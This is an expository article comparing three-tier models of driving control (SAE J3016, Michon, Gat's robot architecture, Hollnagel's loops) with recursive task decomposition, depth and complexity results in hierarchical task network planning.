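# Recursive Task Decomposition and Three-Tier Models of Control

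## Three tiers of driving and trees of subtasks

A three-tier model of control sorts the work in an activity into three kinds. In models of driving, these are strategic (where to go), tactical (which manoeuvre to make) and operational (steering and braking). Recursive task decomposition instead splits a task into subtasks, then splits any that are still too big, until a person or machine can do each piece directly. This method is common in AI planning, the study of how software can work out a course of action, and many AI agents now work in a similar way.

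The three tiers of driving and trees of subtasks both connect large intentions to small actions, and both are usually drawn with the big decisions at the top, so they are easy to confuse. Anyone who wants to grade the autonomy of AI agents has a particular reason to treat them as the same, because the best-known scale of machine autonomy is the one for cars, and its definitions rely on the three tiers.

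### The three tiers

That scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard that engineers and lawyers mostly call J3016. SAE, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued it in 2014 and wrote the 2021 revision with the International Organization for Standardization. Near the end of the document, SAE divides driving into three types of "driver effort" and credits the division to a 1985 chapter by the psychologist John Michon.

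Strategic effort is trip planning, which includes deciding whether, when and where to go, how to travel and which route to take. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic during the trip. SAE's examples are deciding whether and when to overtake or change lanes, selecting an appropriate speed, and checking the mirrors. Operational effort consists of split-second reactions that SAE describes as "pre-cognitive or innate", such as the tiny corrections to steering, braking and acceleration that keep a car in its lane or avoid a sudden obstacle.

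SAE gives examples of each tier but no test for borderline cases. Judging from the examples, the tiers seem to be different kinds of control, and how long a task takes is at best a clue to its tier. A route may hold for hours and a steering correction for a moment, but a glance in the mirror is also brief, and SAE counts it as tactical, presumably because it serves a decision about a manoeuvre. Choosing to drive at 50 is also tactical, while the small foot movements that hold the car at 50 are operational.

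A driver works on all three tiers at the same time. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, describe a driver who is holding the car's position in the lane while overtaking and keeping track of the fuel and the expected time of arrival. They also mention a 1970 task analysis that divided driving into about 1,700 subtasks. A list that long needs to be organised, and they present Michon's three tiers as one way to do it. Other schemes use different numbers of tiers.

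### The dynamic driving task

Most of J3016 concerns only two of the three tiers, the operational and the tactical. Its central term is the *dynamic driving task*, which covers all the real-time functions in those two tiers that are required to operate a vehicle in road traffic. SAE International lists six subtasks and labels each with its tier or tiers.

| Subtask of the dynamic driving task | Tier |
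|---|---|
| Sideways control of the vehicle by steering | operational |
| Forward control by accelerating and slowing down | operational |
| Monitoring the surroundings: detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response | operational and tactical |
| Carrying out the response to those objects and events | operational and tactical |
| Planning manoeuvres | tactical |
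| Making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures | tactical |

The two middle rows show that the tiers do not cleanly divide even a short list of driving subtasks, though driving is where the tiers are normally used. Braking hard for a child who runs into the road looks operational, and moving out to pass a parked lorry that the driver saw from a long way off looks tactical, yet both are responses to events and fall under the same subtask. SAE itself describes detection and response as "a continuum of activities". A finer list might sort cleanly, but SAE does not offer one, and its list is explicitly open, since the dynamic driving task includes these six subtasks "without limitation".

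The list is also flat, with all six subtasks one level below the whole driving task. A driver who plans a lane change (fifth row) carries it out by steering (first row), but the list doesn't show steering as part of the lane change. SAE does include a schematic of the driving task as nested loops, but warns in the caption that it is not a control diagram.

The table omits strategic choices because SAE deliberately excludes them from the dynamic driving task, on the ground that the user determines them. Software can still make these choices. Route navigation software already makes some, and SAE acknowledges that in a driverless ride-hailing or delivery fleet, a computer may choose the timing, the route and even the destination. In such a fleet, the user is whoever dispatches the vehicles, and the software chooses destinations according to that user's purposes.

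This line is sensible for a standard about who is driving, since a passenger who tells a taxi driver where to go has made a strategic decision without driving. But the line depends on a user outside the driving task deciding what the trip is for, and it does little to describe strategic work itself. A car that picks its own route has automated a strategic decision, but its dynamic driving task stays the same size.

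J3016 is much better known for its six automation levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). These levels grade how the work is divided between a human and a machine. They differ from tiers, which are kinds of work, and a trip involves strategic, tactical and operational work at level 0 just as it does at level 5. Levels and tiers are easy to confuse because many writers, including Hollnagel and colleagues, also call Michon's tiers "levels".

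### Task trees

The other structure starts with a particular task and has no list of kinds. Its clearest definitions come from hierarchical task network planning, a long-established method in AI planning. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha explain in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) that this type of planner receives a sequence of tasks and repeatedly splits each into simpler subtasks until it reaches actions that an agent can execute directly, called *primitive tasks*. A *compound task* is one that the planner must split before an agent can execute it, and a *method* is a rule that gives one way to split it.

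The result is a *task tree*. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) draws primitive tasks as the leaves, where branches end, and compound tasks as the nodes that branch further. It notes that some roboticists call compound tasks "abstract" and primitive tasks "elementary" or "concrete". The *depth* of a subtask is the number of splits between it and the whole task, which has depth 0.

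A journey makes a good example, and planning teachers have used one for years. Nau (2012), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, plans a trip from the University of Maryland to a laboratory in Toulouse. The method for flying has four subtasks, and three of them need splitting again:

- Travel from the university to the laboratory (depth 0, compound)
  - Get a plane ticket (depth 1, compound)
    - Go to a travel website; find flights; buy the ticket (depth 2, primitive)
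  - Travel from the university to the airport (depth 1, compound)
    - Get a taxi; ride; pay the driver (depth 2, primitive)
  - Fly to Toulouse (depth 1, primitive)
  - Travel from Toulouse airport to the laboratory (depth 1, compound)
    - Get a taxi; ride; pay the driver (depth 2, primitive)

The leaves, read from top to bottom, give the plan's ten actions in the order the traveller will perform them. The branches end at different depths. The flight, which takes by far the longest, is at depth 1, while paying a taxi driver is at depth 2. The number of branches also varies, with four under the whole journey and three under each taxi trip. The planner builds the tree while planning the trip. In Nau's version, it first looks for a flight from Baltimore, fails to get a ticket, then goes back and tries Washington's other international airport.

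Tasks of the same kind can have trees of different depths. In another of Nau's examples, a traveller at home with $20 wants to go to a park eight miles away. The planner rejects the method for walking, which applies only up to two miles, and uses the method for taking a taxi, because the traveller can afford the $5.50 fare ($1.50 plus 50 cents a mile). This method splits the trip into three primitive tasks (call the taxi, ride, pay), so the tree stops at depth 1. The trip to Toulouse is also a "travel" task, but it needs two splits.

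In his more recent slides, *HTN Representation and Planning*, Nau (2025) draws each method as a separate node between a task and its subtasks. Counting lines on that drawing therefore gives about twice the depth that counting splits does.

### Tasks that contain themselves

"Travel" is a *recursive task*, meaning that its subtasks can include a smaller task of the same kind. Two of the four subtasks in the method for flying, for example, are themselves journeys. This property matters more than any other for the comparison with tiers.

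In the Toulouse example, the recursion stops at once because the method for flying applies only to long distances, and the inner journeys are short enough for a taxi. Suppose instead that the traveller lives so far from the nearest airport that getting there also counts as long-distance, and that no other method fits. The planner would then apply the method for flying to the journey to the airport, which would produce that same journey again as a subtask, and the decomposition would never end.

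Only recursive tasks carry this risk. *SibylSat* (2024), a paper about a planner of the same name, notes that repeatedly splitting a non-recursive task always comes to an end. For recursive tasks, it proposes a rule that no task may have an identical task anywhere beneath it. This would rule out the case of the traveller who can never reach the airport, but still allow the ordinary trip to Toulouse, since the journey to the airport is smaller than the journey that contains it.

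"Depth" can therefore mean the depth of a single finished tree, which is always finite, or the limit, if any, that the methods put on the depth of every tree a planner could build with them. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) defines maximum depth in the second sense. It is 0 when every task is already primitive. Otherwise it is the smallest number of rounds of splitting that is sure to leave only primitive tasks, whichever methods the planner picks. If splitting a task can lead back to the same task, no number is enough and the maximum depth is infinite. Without the long-distance condition, Nau's travel methods have infinite maximum depth, although the tree for Toulouse stops at depth 2.

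Recursion can also make a tree deep without risking an endless loop. *Hierarchical Task Networks*, a set of course slides from Edinburgh, describes a crane moving a stack of containers from one pile to another. The method is to move the topmost container and then move the remaining stack. Moving one container takes two primitive actions, a "take" and a "put". These are at depth 2 for the first container, depth 3 for the second, and so on. A stack of three containers therefore gives a tree of depth 4 and a stack of thirty gives a tree of depth 31, though the crane performs the same two actions for every container.

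### What the comparison has to settle

The crane example shows that depth and tier are very different ideas. Depth depends on how a subtask came about, so the same work can have different depths in different trees. A taxi ride to the airport is at depth 1 if the airport is the traveller's destination, and at depth 2 if the traveller then takes a flight. Tier is supposed to depend on the character of the work, which is the same in both cases.

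Whether a task is "primitive" also depends on the planner. The traveller's planner treats "ride" as a single action, but for the taxi driver it includes choosing a route (strategic), changing lanes (tactical) and keeping the steering wheel steady (operational). A leaf of a task tree therefore need not be operational in SAE's sense, because it is just a task that the planner had no need to split further.

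A fixed number of tiers is still compatible in principle with an unlimited number of splits, because tasks at many depths could share a tier, much as 1,700 subtasks of driving can share three tiers. For the two structures to fit together, any task tree, however deep, would need a rule that assigns each of its tasks to exactly one tier. The rule would have to go by the kind of control involved, not the number of splits. It should also respect the order of the tiers, so that a strategic task is never part of an operational one. And "strategic", "tactical" and "operational" would have to keep roughly the meanings they have for a driver, since otherwise they would only be names for top, middle and bottom.

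SAE International does not vouch for the last condition. After defining the tiers, it cautions that the three terms "may have different meanings in other contexts" and that its definitions are meant for its own document. A software agent that splits a research project into subtasks, and splits those again, is another context. Is there a similar rule for such an agent, or do three tiers fit driving because of something particular to driving?

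## Why three tiers, and whether driving itself has three

If driving really has three tiers, it should be possible to count them without choosing the number beforehand. That requires a stricter definition of a tier than "a place in an ordering", because the parts of driving can be ordered in many ways, most of which have no natural number of places.

*Analysis of the Driving Task* (Griep, 1972) gives an ordering of this kind. It describes a journey by its distance, then its average speed, then how the speed varies, then the average acceleration in each change of speed, then how the acceleration varies, and ends the list with "And so on". The order makes sense because each item is more detailed than the last and varies more from moment to moment, but nothing about the third item or the fifth is a reason to stop there.

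Each tier should have its own time scale, kind of information and type of control. The time scale is roughly how long a decision stands before someone has to reconsider it. Griep notes that a driver choosing a route can use a map or a road number, which will be just as useful tomorrow. To steer, the driver needs to know the car's current distance from the edge of the road and have a feel for how the car responds with its present load and in the present wind.

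The types of control come from engineering. In *closed-loop* control, the driver keeps measuring an error and correcting it, as a thermostat does with temperature. In *open-loop* control, the driver acts on a plan or prediction and checks the result later, if at all.

These properties also have to change together. If decisions last longer and longer while the information and the control stay the same, there is one tier, some of whose work is slow. The activity itself has a boundary where all three change at about the same point, and the number of tiers is the number of such boundaries plus one.

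### Time scales

The most obvious reason to expect only a few tiers is time. Allen and others divided driving into three on this basis in 1970, before Michon did. *Cognitive Modelling and Computational Simulation of Drivers Mental Activities* (Bellet, Bailly and colleagues, 2007) describes their scheme. The lowest tier, "microperformance", is mostly steering and speed control, with feedback loops on the order of seconds. In the middle tier, "situational performance", the driver reads the road and the traffic and selects a suitable response. The highest, "macroperformance", covers trip planning and route finding, on a time scale that can be hours. These correspond closely to Michon's operational, tactical and strategic tiers.

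Driving involves decisions on timescales from a second to an hour, a 3,600-fold range, which makes it hard to see how one process could handle them all. A driver who reconsidered the route before every steering correction would steer too late to stay on the road. These are good grounds for at least two tiers, but the range of timescales does not determine how many tiers belong in between.

Engineers have used more than three tiers. Albus's *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* describes a control system with many layers of computing nodes. One version for military vehicles has seven planning horizons: 0.05 seconds, 0.5 seconds, 5 seconds, 50 seconds, 10 minutes, 2 hours and 24 hours. The four shortest belong to a single vehicle and the rest to groups of vehicles. Each horizon is ten or twelve times as long as the one below, so the rates are well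 separated, but the spacing is too even to divide them into three groups. The nodes also share a design, with elements for sensing, modelling the world, judging value and generating behaviour, although Albus describes the behaviour at the lower levels as reactive.

### Gat's argument from what a robot stores

The best argument for exactly three tiers comes from robotics. In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), Gat, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, asked why several groups of robot builders had ended up with three main components, and whether three was "just an aesthetically pleasing number or a coincidence". Gat thought there was a sound reason.

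Until the mid-1980s, a typical robot built a model of the world from sensor data, made a plan and carried it out. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step went wrong, the robot still went on to the next, in a situation the plan had not allowed for. Somebody often had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button, which Gat calls "running researcher syndrome".

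The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite approach and built robots that stored almost nothing and reacted to their sensors. These robots were quick, but a sonar pulse that hits a smooth wall at an angle can bounce away and never return to the sensor. A robot that cannot remember detecting the wall a moment ago may then drive into it.

Gat traces both problems to *internal state*, meaning the information that a robot stores. Stored information can stop matching the world, while a robot without any depends entirely on unreliable sensors. The solution was to separate algorithms by the state they need:

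- The *controller* uses little or no stored information. It runs fast closed loops, such as following a wall.
- The *sequencer* uses memories of the past. It chooses which of the controller's behaviours to run next, and may keep track of which doors the robot has already tried.
- The *deliberator* uses predictions of the future. It does the slow work, such as searching for a path through a maze.

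This nearly meets the definition of a tier, since speed, information and type of control all change together. Gat adds that at least three groups reached similar designs at about the same time, working more or less independently. That is some evidence for three tiers, though the groups were all trying to fix the same faults in the same sort of machine.

It is less clear whether the argument makes three tiers necessary. The list "none, past, future" omits the present, although Gat also mentions state about the present, in the form of world models. The architecture has no separate component for the present, and Gat later lists world modelling among the issues it largely ignores. "The future" is also a broad category. An engineer could reasonably put a plan for the next minute and a plan for the next day in separate tiers, even though both contain predictions.

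Gat writes that the guidelines for the architecture "are not derived from fundamental theoretical considerations" but from observing robots' surroundings and the algorithms that worked in them. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. If the surroundings changed slowly enough, or if someone built a fast enough planner, the controller could contain the planner, and the robot would have the older design again. In 1998 nobody could build a planner that fast for realistic surroundings. The number of tiers therefore depends partly on how fast computers can plan.

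Even on his own robots, Gat crossed the boundaries between tiers when necessary. A small robot called Alfred was the only one to complete a maze navigation event at a 1993 contest. Its response to a collision should ideally have been in the sequencer. But Alfred detected collisions only from the strain on its motors, and it had to back away quickly to relieve that strain, so Gat put the response in the controller.

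Which tier is in control also varies. In one version of the architecture, the deliberator produces plans for the sequencer to carry out. In Gat's version, the sequencer is in control and queries the deliberator when needed.

Gat's three components also don't match the three tiers of driving. Overtaking is tactical, but the driver has to predict where the oncoming lorry will be in ten seconds, and Gat assigns prediction to the deliberator. Even steering involves prediction. *Driver support systems and traffic safety* (Kuiken and Heijer, 1995) reviews research showing that drivers steer open-loop some of the time, without continuously correcting their path, and rely on an internal model of how the car, the road and other road users will behave. Both schemes have three parts but divide the work differently, so neither is much evidence for the other.

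### Simon's test for a real boundary

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers a more general way to find tiers. Herbert Simon argued that part of a complex system can reasonably be treated as a unit when the system has *near-decomposability*, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger or faster than interactions between parts, which are weak but not zero.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

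Simon concludes that in systems like this, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run. Once temperatures have evened out across the cubicles in a room, for example, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature will change.

Near-decomposability is a good fit for the two extremes of driving, steering and choosing a route. Over the next second, the car's position in its lane depends on the steering wheel, the road's camber and the wind, and hardly at all on whether the driver is going to Leeds or York. Over the next hour, the driver makes thousands of steering corrections, but they affect the choice of route only through their overall result, that the car is still on the road and making progress. A navigator needs to know where the car is and how fast it is progressing,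 much as the observer of the building needs one thermometer per room.

The test, however, yields as many levels as there are gaps in the strength of the interactions, so it gives no reason to expect three. In chemistry, Simon points out, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 for hydrogen bonds. A cut-off just below the covalent bonds divides matter into molecules and leaves the weaker bonds as forces between them. Simon also considers it "somewhat arbitrary" where one stops dividing. In a later passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Decomposable System*, he describes a decomposable system as boxes within boxes "with an arbitrary number of levels".

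### Four loops instead of three

The most direct challenge to three tiers is the model that Hollnagel and colleagues developed in a project at the carmaker Saab. It has four control loops, which all run at the same time. *Tracking* maintains the car's speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. *Regulating* sets the targets for tracking, such as a particular speed or a place in the traffic. *Monitoring* checks the traffic, road signs, and the car's condition and location, and produces plans for the loops below. *Targeting* sets the destination and the criteria for the drive.

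| Loop | Type of control | Typical duration | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | goal setting, open-loop | minutes | seldom, mostly before the journey |
| Monitoring | mixed | 10 minutes to the whole journey | continuous for traffic and hazards, at intervals for the car |
| Regulating | anticipatory, mostly closed-loop | 1 second to 1 minute | very often in town, less in the country |
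| Tracking | compensatory, closed-loop | under 1 second | continuous |

The durations in the table show that a higher tier is not always slower. Targeting takes minutes, while monitoring, the loop below it, can last for the whole journey. This is probably because the table gives the time the work takes, not how long its result stands. Choosing a destination may take two minutes and settle the next four hours. If the loops are ranked by how long their results stand, targeting is clearly the slowest and the usual order returns. But sorting tasks into tiers by how long they take would put targeting below monitoring.

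Tracking corresponds to the operational tier, regulating roughly to the tactical and targeting to the strategic. Monitoring is harder to place, because watching for hazards is close to what SAE International calls tactical, while checking the fuel and the distance to the destination serves the whole trip. A supporter of three tiers could split monitoring between the tactical and the strategic. Hollnagel and colleagues could reply that drivers do it as one continuing activity. Both descriptions fit the same driver, and the durations give no reason to prefer either.

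### Can only one tier be in control?

Hollnagel and colleagues have another objection, which does not depend on the number of tiers. Michon wrote that a comprehensive model of driving should include a structure that "enables control to switch from one level to the other" at the right moments. Hollnagel and colleagues take this to mean that only one tier can be in control at a time. They argue that drivers pursue several goals at once, so a practical model must allow control on several tiers simultaneously.

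This is a natural reading of "switch", but Michon's sentence could also mean that the driver's attention moves between tiers while work on the others continues. An experiment by Ward, Cooper and Strayer (2013), in *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, helps to separate these possibilities. They measured how much the car's position in its lane varied when 27 licensed drivers drove with and without gusts of wind, in some conditions while doing a second mental task.

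On a strict switching view, the second task should make lane-keeping worse in any weather. Ward and colleagues attribute this prediction to a well-known computer model of the driver, which Salvucci describes in *Modeling Driver Behavior* (2006). The model's central processor handles one thing at a time, so it has to interrupt lane-keeping to handle the other task.

Having something else to think about made drivers worse at keeping their lane in wind, as predicted, but better at it without wind. Ward and colleagues explain this with an outer loop that needs attention and an inner loop that runs automatically and suffers when attention interferes. Skilled typists similarly get worse when they attend to individual keystrokes.

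The calm condition supports Hollnagel and colleagues, because something was holding the car in its lane while the driver's attention was elsewhere. The windy condition also gives some support to Michon's requirement, because a task that had run by itself now needed attention. A good model of a driver would need both features. Either way, the objection counts against a theory of how control passes between tiers, not against the classification, because three kinds of work can go on at once.

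However, the experiment creates a different problem for the classification. J3016 counts lane-keeping as operational because it normally takes no thought, but it takes conscious attention in a crosswind, and a learner has to attend to it in any weather. The type of control depends on the driver's skill and the conditions as well as the task, so even a detailed list of tasks does not settle which tier each one belongs to.

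### Other ways of counting

McKnight and Adams drew up the 1970 list of 1,700 subtasks to help design driving lessons. *Driver Education Task Analysis* (McKnight and Adams, 1972) sets out their method. A panel of traffic safety experts judged which behaviours were essential for every new driver. A long list is an advantage when designing lessons, because an instructor doesn't want to leave anything out.

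Kuiken and Heijer wanted to evaluate electronic aids for drivers, and doubted that such a list would help them. The list gives the actions a driver should take but leaves out the mental processes behind them. It also doesn't specify the choice of speed and position, which they thought safety ultimately depends on. They preferred three tiers, partly because a researcher can count navigation errors when testing a navigation aid, and manoeuvring or control errors when testing other devices.

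Griep's main scheme, which predates Michon's chapter by 13 years, has four levels because it separates the choice of destination and vehicle from the choice of route. Griep then sets the first choice aside as a matter for sociologists, which leaves three levels. *Driver Competence in a Hierarchical Perspective* (Peräaho, Keskinen and Hatakka, 2003) adds a fourth level at the top of the hierarchy, "goals for life and skills for living". This level makes sense for people who train young drivers, but data about the car would not reveal it.

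Two other schemes also have three levels but define them differently. *A Three-Level Control Architecture for Autonomous Vehicle Driving* (Miura, Ito and Shirai, 1997) describes an operational and a tactical level, but its top level is "meta-tactical". This level determines which tactical planning procedure to start and when, so it manages computation rather than choosing a route.

In *Prospects of a Mathematical Theory of Human Behavior in Complex Man-Machine Systems*, Johannsen and Rouse each began by writing down in detail how they would drive from one's house to the other's. They sorted the activities into six levels, from reaching and twisting at the bottom to "reflecting and daydreaming" at the top. They then dropped the daydreaming and condensed the rest into three: interpreting sensory input, planning, and carrying out plans. These are closer to stages of information processing than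 to Michon's tiers. Johannsen and Rouse also remark that controlling the car is itself best described as having several levels.

### What kind of fact "three" is

Most of these schemes put steering and speed control near the bottom, and they disagree mostly about what lies above. The lower boundary is the most plausibly physical one. A car can leave its lane within seconds whatever its driver is thinking about, so something has to correct its path that quickly, using current information. Wind or inexperience can shift some of the work across the boundary, but the car still needs fast correction.

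The evidence for separate tiers is weaker higher up. Monitoring connects choosing a gap in the traffic with choosing a city to visit, although the two differ enough that anyone comparing only them would put them in separate tiers. The seven horizons of the military architecture show that an engineer can fill the space between them with evenly spaced steps. Models also differ in what they put at the top, which may be the route, the destination or the driver's goals in life.

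The separation of rates is therefore a physical fact about driving, but the division into three tiers is not. In a robot, using three tiers is a design choice, and how sensible it is depends on the speed of the available planners. In research on drivers and in J3016, it is a convention, useful for asking which errors an aid prevents or which decisions belong to the passenger. Other divisions could also fit the facts, and the usefulness of this one in a car is no evidence that the same three tiers will turn up elsewhere.

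## Hierarchical task networks: planning rules that set no depth

The designer of a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner writes down the tasks and the methods for splitting them. These determine the depth of every possible task tree, so the designer never has to choose a number of tiers. Some sets of methods never produce a tree deeper than 2, while others set no limit on depth, and two such sets can differ by only a single line.

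### The formal definition

Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, give a compact definition. An HTN problem consists of:

- a finite set of *facts*, such as "the cup is on the table"; the facts that are true at a given moment make up the *state*
- a finite set of primitive tasks, each with preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes
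- a finite set of compound tasks
- a finite set of methods, each of which pairs a compound task with a *task network*, meaning a collection of tasks with constraints on their order
- an initial task network, an initial state and a goal, which may be empty.

A primitive task is executable in state *s* if its preconditions *pre* are all true there (*pre* ⊆ *s*). Executing it changes the state to (*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*, where *del* and *add* are the sets of facts it deletes and adds.

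The planner picks a compound task in the network and one of that task's methods, then replaces the task with the method's network. The new tasks take on the old one's ordering constraints, so anything that had to come before the old task must now come before all of the new ones. The planner repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. It then looks for a plan, which is an ordering of those tasks that respects all the constraints, in which every task is executable when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end.

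Bercher and Höller (2018), in *Tutorial*, illustrate this with a robot hand that moves objects. The compound task "move" has one method, "pick, then place". Picking up an object requires an open hand and leaves the hand closed around the object. Placing the object opens the hand again. If the initial network contains two moves, one for a cup and one for a plate, in either order, then decomposing both gives four primitive tasks, and each "pick" must come before its own "place". Six orderings satisfy these constraints, but only two are executable, because the robot has to put down one object before it can pick up the other.

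Conflicts between branches can be less obvious. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) describes a trip to Las Vegas in which "go to Las Vegas" splits into renting a car and driving. If the rental uses up all the money, the traveller can't see a show. Checking each branch separately would miss this conflict because "see a show" is in a different part of the tree.

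HTN planning also differs from *classical planning*, which has no compound tasks. A classical planner has a goal and a list of actions, and may use any sequence of those actions that achieves the goal. An HTN planner may use only actions that come from its methods. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, give the example of a round trip to New York. The traveller ends up where the trip began, so a classical planner that has only that final state as its goal could return an empty plan. An empty plan would not accomplish the compound task "make a round trip".

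### Two recursive tasks

The smallest example of unlimited depth has one compound task, *c*, and one primitive task, *p*. There are two methods: split *c* into "*p*, then *c*", or split it into *p* alone. This is the tree for a plan of three steps:

- *c* (depth 0)
  - *p* (depth 1)
  - *c* (depth 1)
    - *p* (depth 2)
    - *c* (depth 2)
      - *p* (depth 3)

As in the tree for the trip to Toulouse, the branches end at different depths because one method mixes a primitive subtask with a compound one. A plan of *n* steps has a tree of depth *n*. A depth limit of 3 therefore allows only the plans with one, two and three steps. It rules out a fourth step, even though that step is the same action as the other three.

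The other example is a building in which each door leads to another. The compound task is "go further in", and its main method is "open a door, go further in, close the door". For the last door, the method is "open, close". With three doors, the plan is "open, open, open, close, close, close". With *n* doors, the tree again has depth *n*, so a depth limit of 3 allows at most three doors.

The two trees grow in the same way, but the work in them is different. Repeating *p* doesn't need a tree, because an instruction to do *p* and then either stop or repeat gives the same plans, and one can follow it without counting the rounds. Every round is the same kind of work, so the whole loop could belong to one tier. The same is true of the crane that moves a stack of containers, which could repeat "take, put" until the stack is gone.

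At the seventh door, by contrast, seven doors still need closing, and something has to keep track of them. In a real building, the open doors may be a sufficient record, since a person walking back out can close each one they pass. That fails if some doors were already open and should stay open. It also relies on the building to store one piece of information per door.

The same is true in the formal version, where any record outside the task network has to consist of facts. Ten facts of the form "door 7 is open" are enough for ten doors but not for eleven. More generally, a problem with *F* facts has at most 2^*F* states, so if the number of openings can exceed that, two different numbers of openings, say three and seven, must lead to the same state. The same actions are possible from that state in both cases, so without a task network nothing prevents a plan from opening seven doors and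 closing three. The method for doors handles every number correctly because it adds each "open" to the network together with its own "close".

### Plans as a formal language

Linguists and computer scientists have long distinguished repetition from nesting. Höller, Behnke and colleagues applied the tools of those fields to planning in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*. They treat each action as a letter, each plan as a word, and the set of all plans for a problem as a language. They can then place each type of planning in the Chomsky hierarchy, a standard ranking of languages by the rules needed to generate them.

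The *regular* languages are near the bottom. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise them. One example is any number of *p*s in a row. The *context-free* languages come next and allow nesting, such as correctly matched brackets or *n* openings followed by *n* closings. The *context-sensitive* languages are above the context-free ones.

An HTN problem is *totally ordered* if every task network in it puts its tasks in a single sequence. Höller and colleagues proved that totally ordered problems generate exactly the context-free languages. Compound tasks correspond to a grammar's categories (such as "noun phrase"), primitive tasks to its words, and methods to its rules.

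Classical planning is weaker. In *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016) found that basic classical planning generates only some of the regular languages. It can't require an action to happen exactly three times in a row, because immediately repeating an action doesn't change the state further. If actions can have effects that depend on the current state, called conditional effects, classical planning generates all the regular languages but no others, so it still can't handle the doors example.

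When tasks are only partially ordered, HTN planning can generate languages that are not context-free. Suppose two people each go through a building of nested doors at the same time, and their actions can mix in any order. Each must close as many doors as they opened, but the two numbers are independent. Höller and colleagues used a problem with this structure in their proof. They also proved an upper limit, that every HTN language is context-sensitive.

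All of this depends on the planner using only actions that its methods supply. A variant called *task insertion* lets it add others. Höller and colleagues explain that the planner can then stop every recursion at the first opportunity and insert whatever is missing, so the languages are only a subset of the regular ones. The planner could still follow the method for doors, but the method would no longer guarantee equal numbers of openings and closings.

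### Why non-recursive methods run out

Without recursion, the set of possible plans is finite. Suppose that a problem has *k* compound tasks and that no series of splits leads from a task back to itself. Each compound task can then appear at most once on any branch, so no branch has more than *k* splits. If no method has more than *m* subtasks, the tree has at most *m*^*k* leaves. Each split has finitely many methods to choose from, so there are finitely many trees, and each tree has finitely many orderings. The trees can still be large, since ten compound tasks and methods with four subtasks could give a tree with 4^10 leaves, just over a million.

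Erol and colleagues express the condition by giving every task a whole number from 0 to *k*, with 0 for primitive tasks. Every method must break its task into tasks with lower numbers, so no tree can be deeper than *k*. They mention manufacturing as a natural fit, where a factory makes components and then combines them. This numbering is the closest thing in the theory to a fixed set of tiers. If strategic tasks had the number 2, tactical tasks 1 and operational tasks 0, every split would have to lead to a lower tier and no tree could be deeper than 2.

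The numbers, however, are assigned to particular tasks rather than to kinds of task. "Travel to Toulouse" can have the number 2 and "travel to the airport" the number 1, although both are travel. Likewise, the task of going through the remaining doors can be numbered by how many doors are left, so a building with thirty doors satisfies the condition with *k* = 30. A recursive kind of task can therefore have a limited depth in each problem even though no single limit covers all problems.

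### How hard it is to tell whether a plan exists

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning in general, with no limit on depth, is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can correctly tell for every problem whether a plan exists. It is still *semi-decidable*, because a program that tries every decomposition in turn will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there is none.

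Restrictions on the methods can make the question decidable. The table gives the results for *variable-free* problems, which list every task individually instead of using templates such as "travel from *x* to *y*". The undecidability result and the results for regular problems come from Erol and colleagues. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) supplied or completed the rest.

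| Restriction | What it forbids | Partial order allowed | Totally ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Tail-recursive | recursion through any subtask but the last | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Non-recursive | all recursion | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Regular | a second compound task in any network, or any task after the compound one | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

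PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. EXPTIME contains the problems it can solve in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those it can solve with exponential memory. NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a computer can check a correctly guessed solution in exponential time. Each class in the sequence PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXPTIME, EXPSPACE includes the one before it. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

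Templates usually raise the complexity by one exponential. Totally ordered problems become 2-EXPTIME-complete (2-EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time), and regular problems become EXPSPACE-complete. With a partial order, tail-recursive problems become 2-EXPSPACE-complete and non-recursive problems become 2-NEXPTIME-complete.

Both entries in the top row of the table allow trees of any depth, but planning is undecidable only when the planner may interleave two tasks, doing part of one, then part of the other. Without interleaving, each task takes the world from one state to another without interruption. Erol and colleagues point out that the planner can then build a table of which tasks can lead from which states to which others. The planner's table has exponentially many entries, which is why planning takes exponential time. But an entry, once worked out, is valid wherever the task appears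 in a tree, so the planner never has to keep track of depth.

Tail-recursive problems also allow any depth. The repetition of *p* is an example, since *c* comes last in its method. Alford and colleagues sort the tasks into *strata*, or layers. The last subtask of a method may stay in the same stratum as the task it came from, and every other subtask must be in a lower one. A problem with very few strata can still have trees of any depth, because a branch can stay in one stratum for any number of steps.

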